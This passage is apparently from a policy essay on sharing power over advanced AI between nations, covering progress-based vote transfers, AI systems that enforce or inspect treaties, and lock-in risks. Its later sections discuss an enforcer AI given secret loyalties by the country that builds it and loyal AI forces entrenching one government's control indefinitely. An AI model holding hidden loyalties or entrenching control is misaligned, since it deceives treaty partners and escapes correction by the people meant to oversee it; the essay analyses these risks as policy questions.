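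Since nobody knows how fast AI will improve, a date chosen in 2026 might seem early but turn out to be late. A treaty could instead tie the transfer of votes to a measure of AI progress. Kaplan discusses a related proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, under which AI companies would adopt common limits on their models and not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible measure of progress is pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. It would be a poor trigger by itself, because it leaves out the skills a model gains in the second stage, such as writing code and solving scientific problems. The project would also have to report its results honestly. Governments could set both a date and a level of progress, and transfer votes when either was reached.

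### Could AI enforce the agreement?

Advanced AI might also make promises easier to enforce. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that if AGI can be given stable goals, governments could create institutions that faithfully carry out an agreement for a very long time. Human officials retire, change their minds or take bribes, but an institution run by AI could keep exact digital copies of its original systems, correct errors in them, and consult an old copy if it was unsure what the founders had meant.

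The members of an AGI project could jointly write the terms of an agreement, train an AI to apply them, and give it control over the project's chips. If the leader refused to accept 40 percent of the votes on the agreed date, the AI would shut down the data centres. The leader would then lose much of what gave it 90 percent of the bargaining power, so it would no longer gain by breaking its promise. The agreement might also make countries less inclined to race, because each could trust that the winner would have to share.

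AI could also help with inspection. In 1946, inspectors who learned enough to reassure Washington would also have learned enough to help it plan an attack on Soviet plants. An AI inspector could examine everything, report only whether a country was complying, and then be deleted. Both sides would have to trust that it had not passed on anything else.

Forethought's piece on grand deals also raises the possibility that some deals would need AI to arbitrate and enforce them, because courts applying common law typically don't enforce contracts over future income, and deals over future influence are legally unclear. Agreements between major powers would also need much better diplomatic frameworks than exist now.

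This has practical difficulties. The country with the best AI would probably build the enforcer, and its partners might not have the expertise to check it. Forethought thinks a single project could more easily give its AI secret loyalties, because fewer independent experts would be able to expose them. The enforcer would also have to be in place before the leader became too strong to need an agreement, but AI reliable enough for the job might not exist until about then. If the methods for aligning AI were still uncertain, giving an AI the power to shut down everyone's data centres would be reckless. Kaplan, writing about AI development rather than treaties, says this uncertainty is why companies must not let AI improve itself without human oversight.

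The same technology could also make a monopoly permanent. An AI that could enforce a sharing agreement for centuries could enforce one government's control for just as long. Past monopolies weakened partly because people were unreliable. Spies passed on atomic secrets, engineers changed employers, and later leaders wanted different things. An army and police force of loyal AI systems would have none of these weaknesses. Finnveden and his co-authors think such institutions could last for millions of years or more, whatever goals they had been given.

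Even an honest agreement could make its founders' mistakes permanent if no one could amend it. A more limited enforcer would reduce that danger. It might control only the chips used to train new models, enforce a single clause such as the change in votes, and shut itself down after a few years unless most members renewed it. It could still fail if the leader had tampered with it, but it would lack the power to rule anyone.
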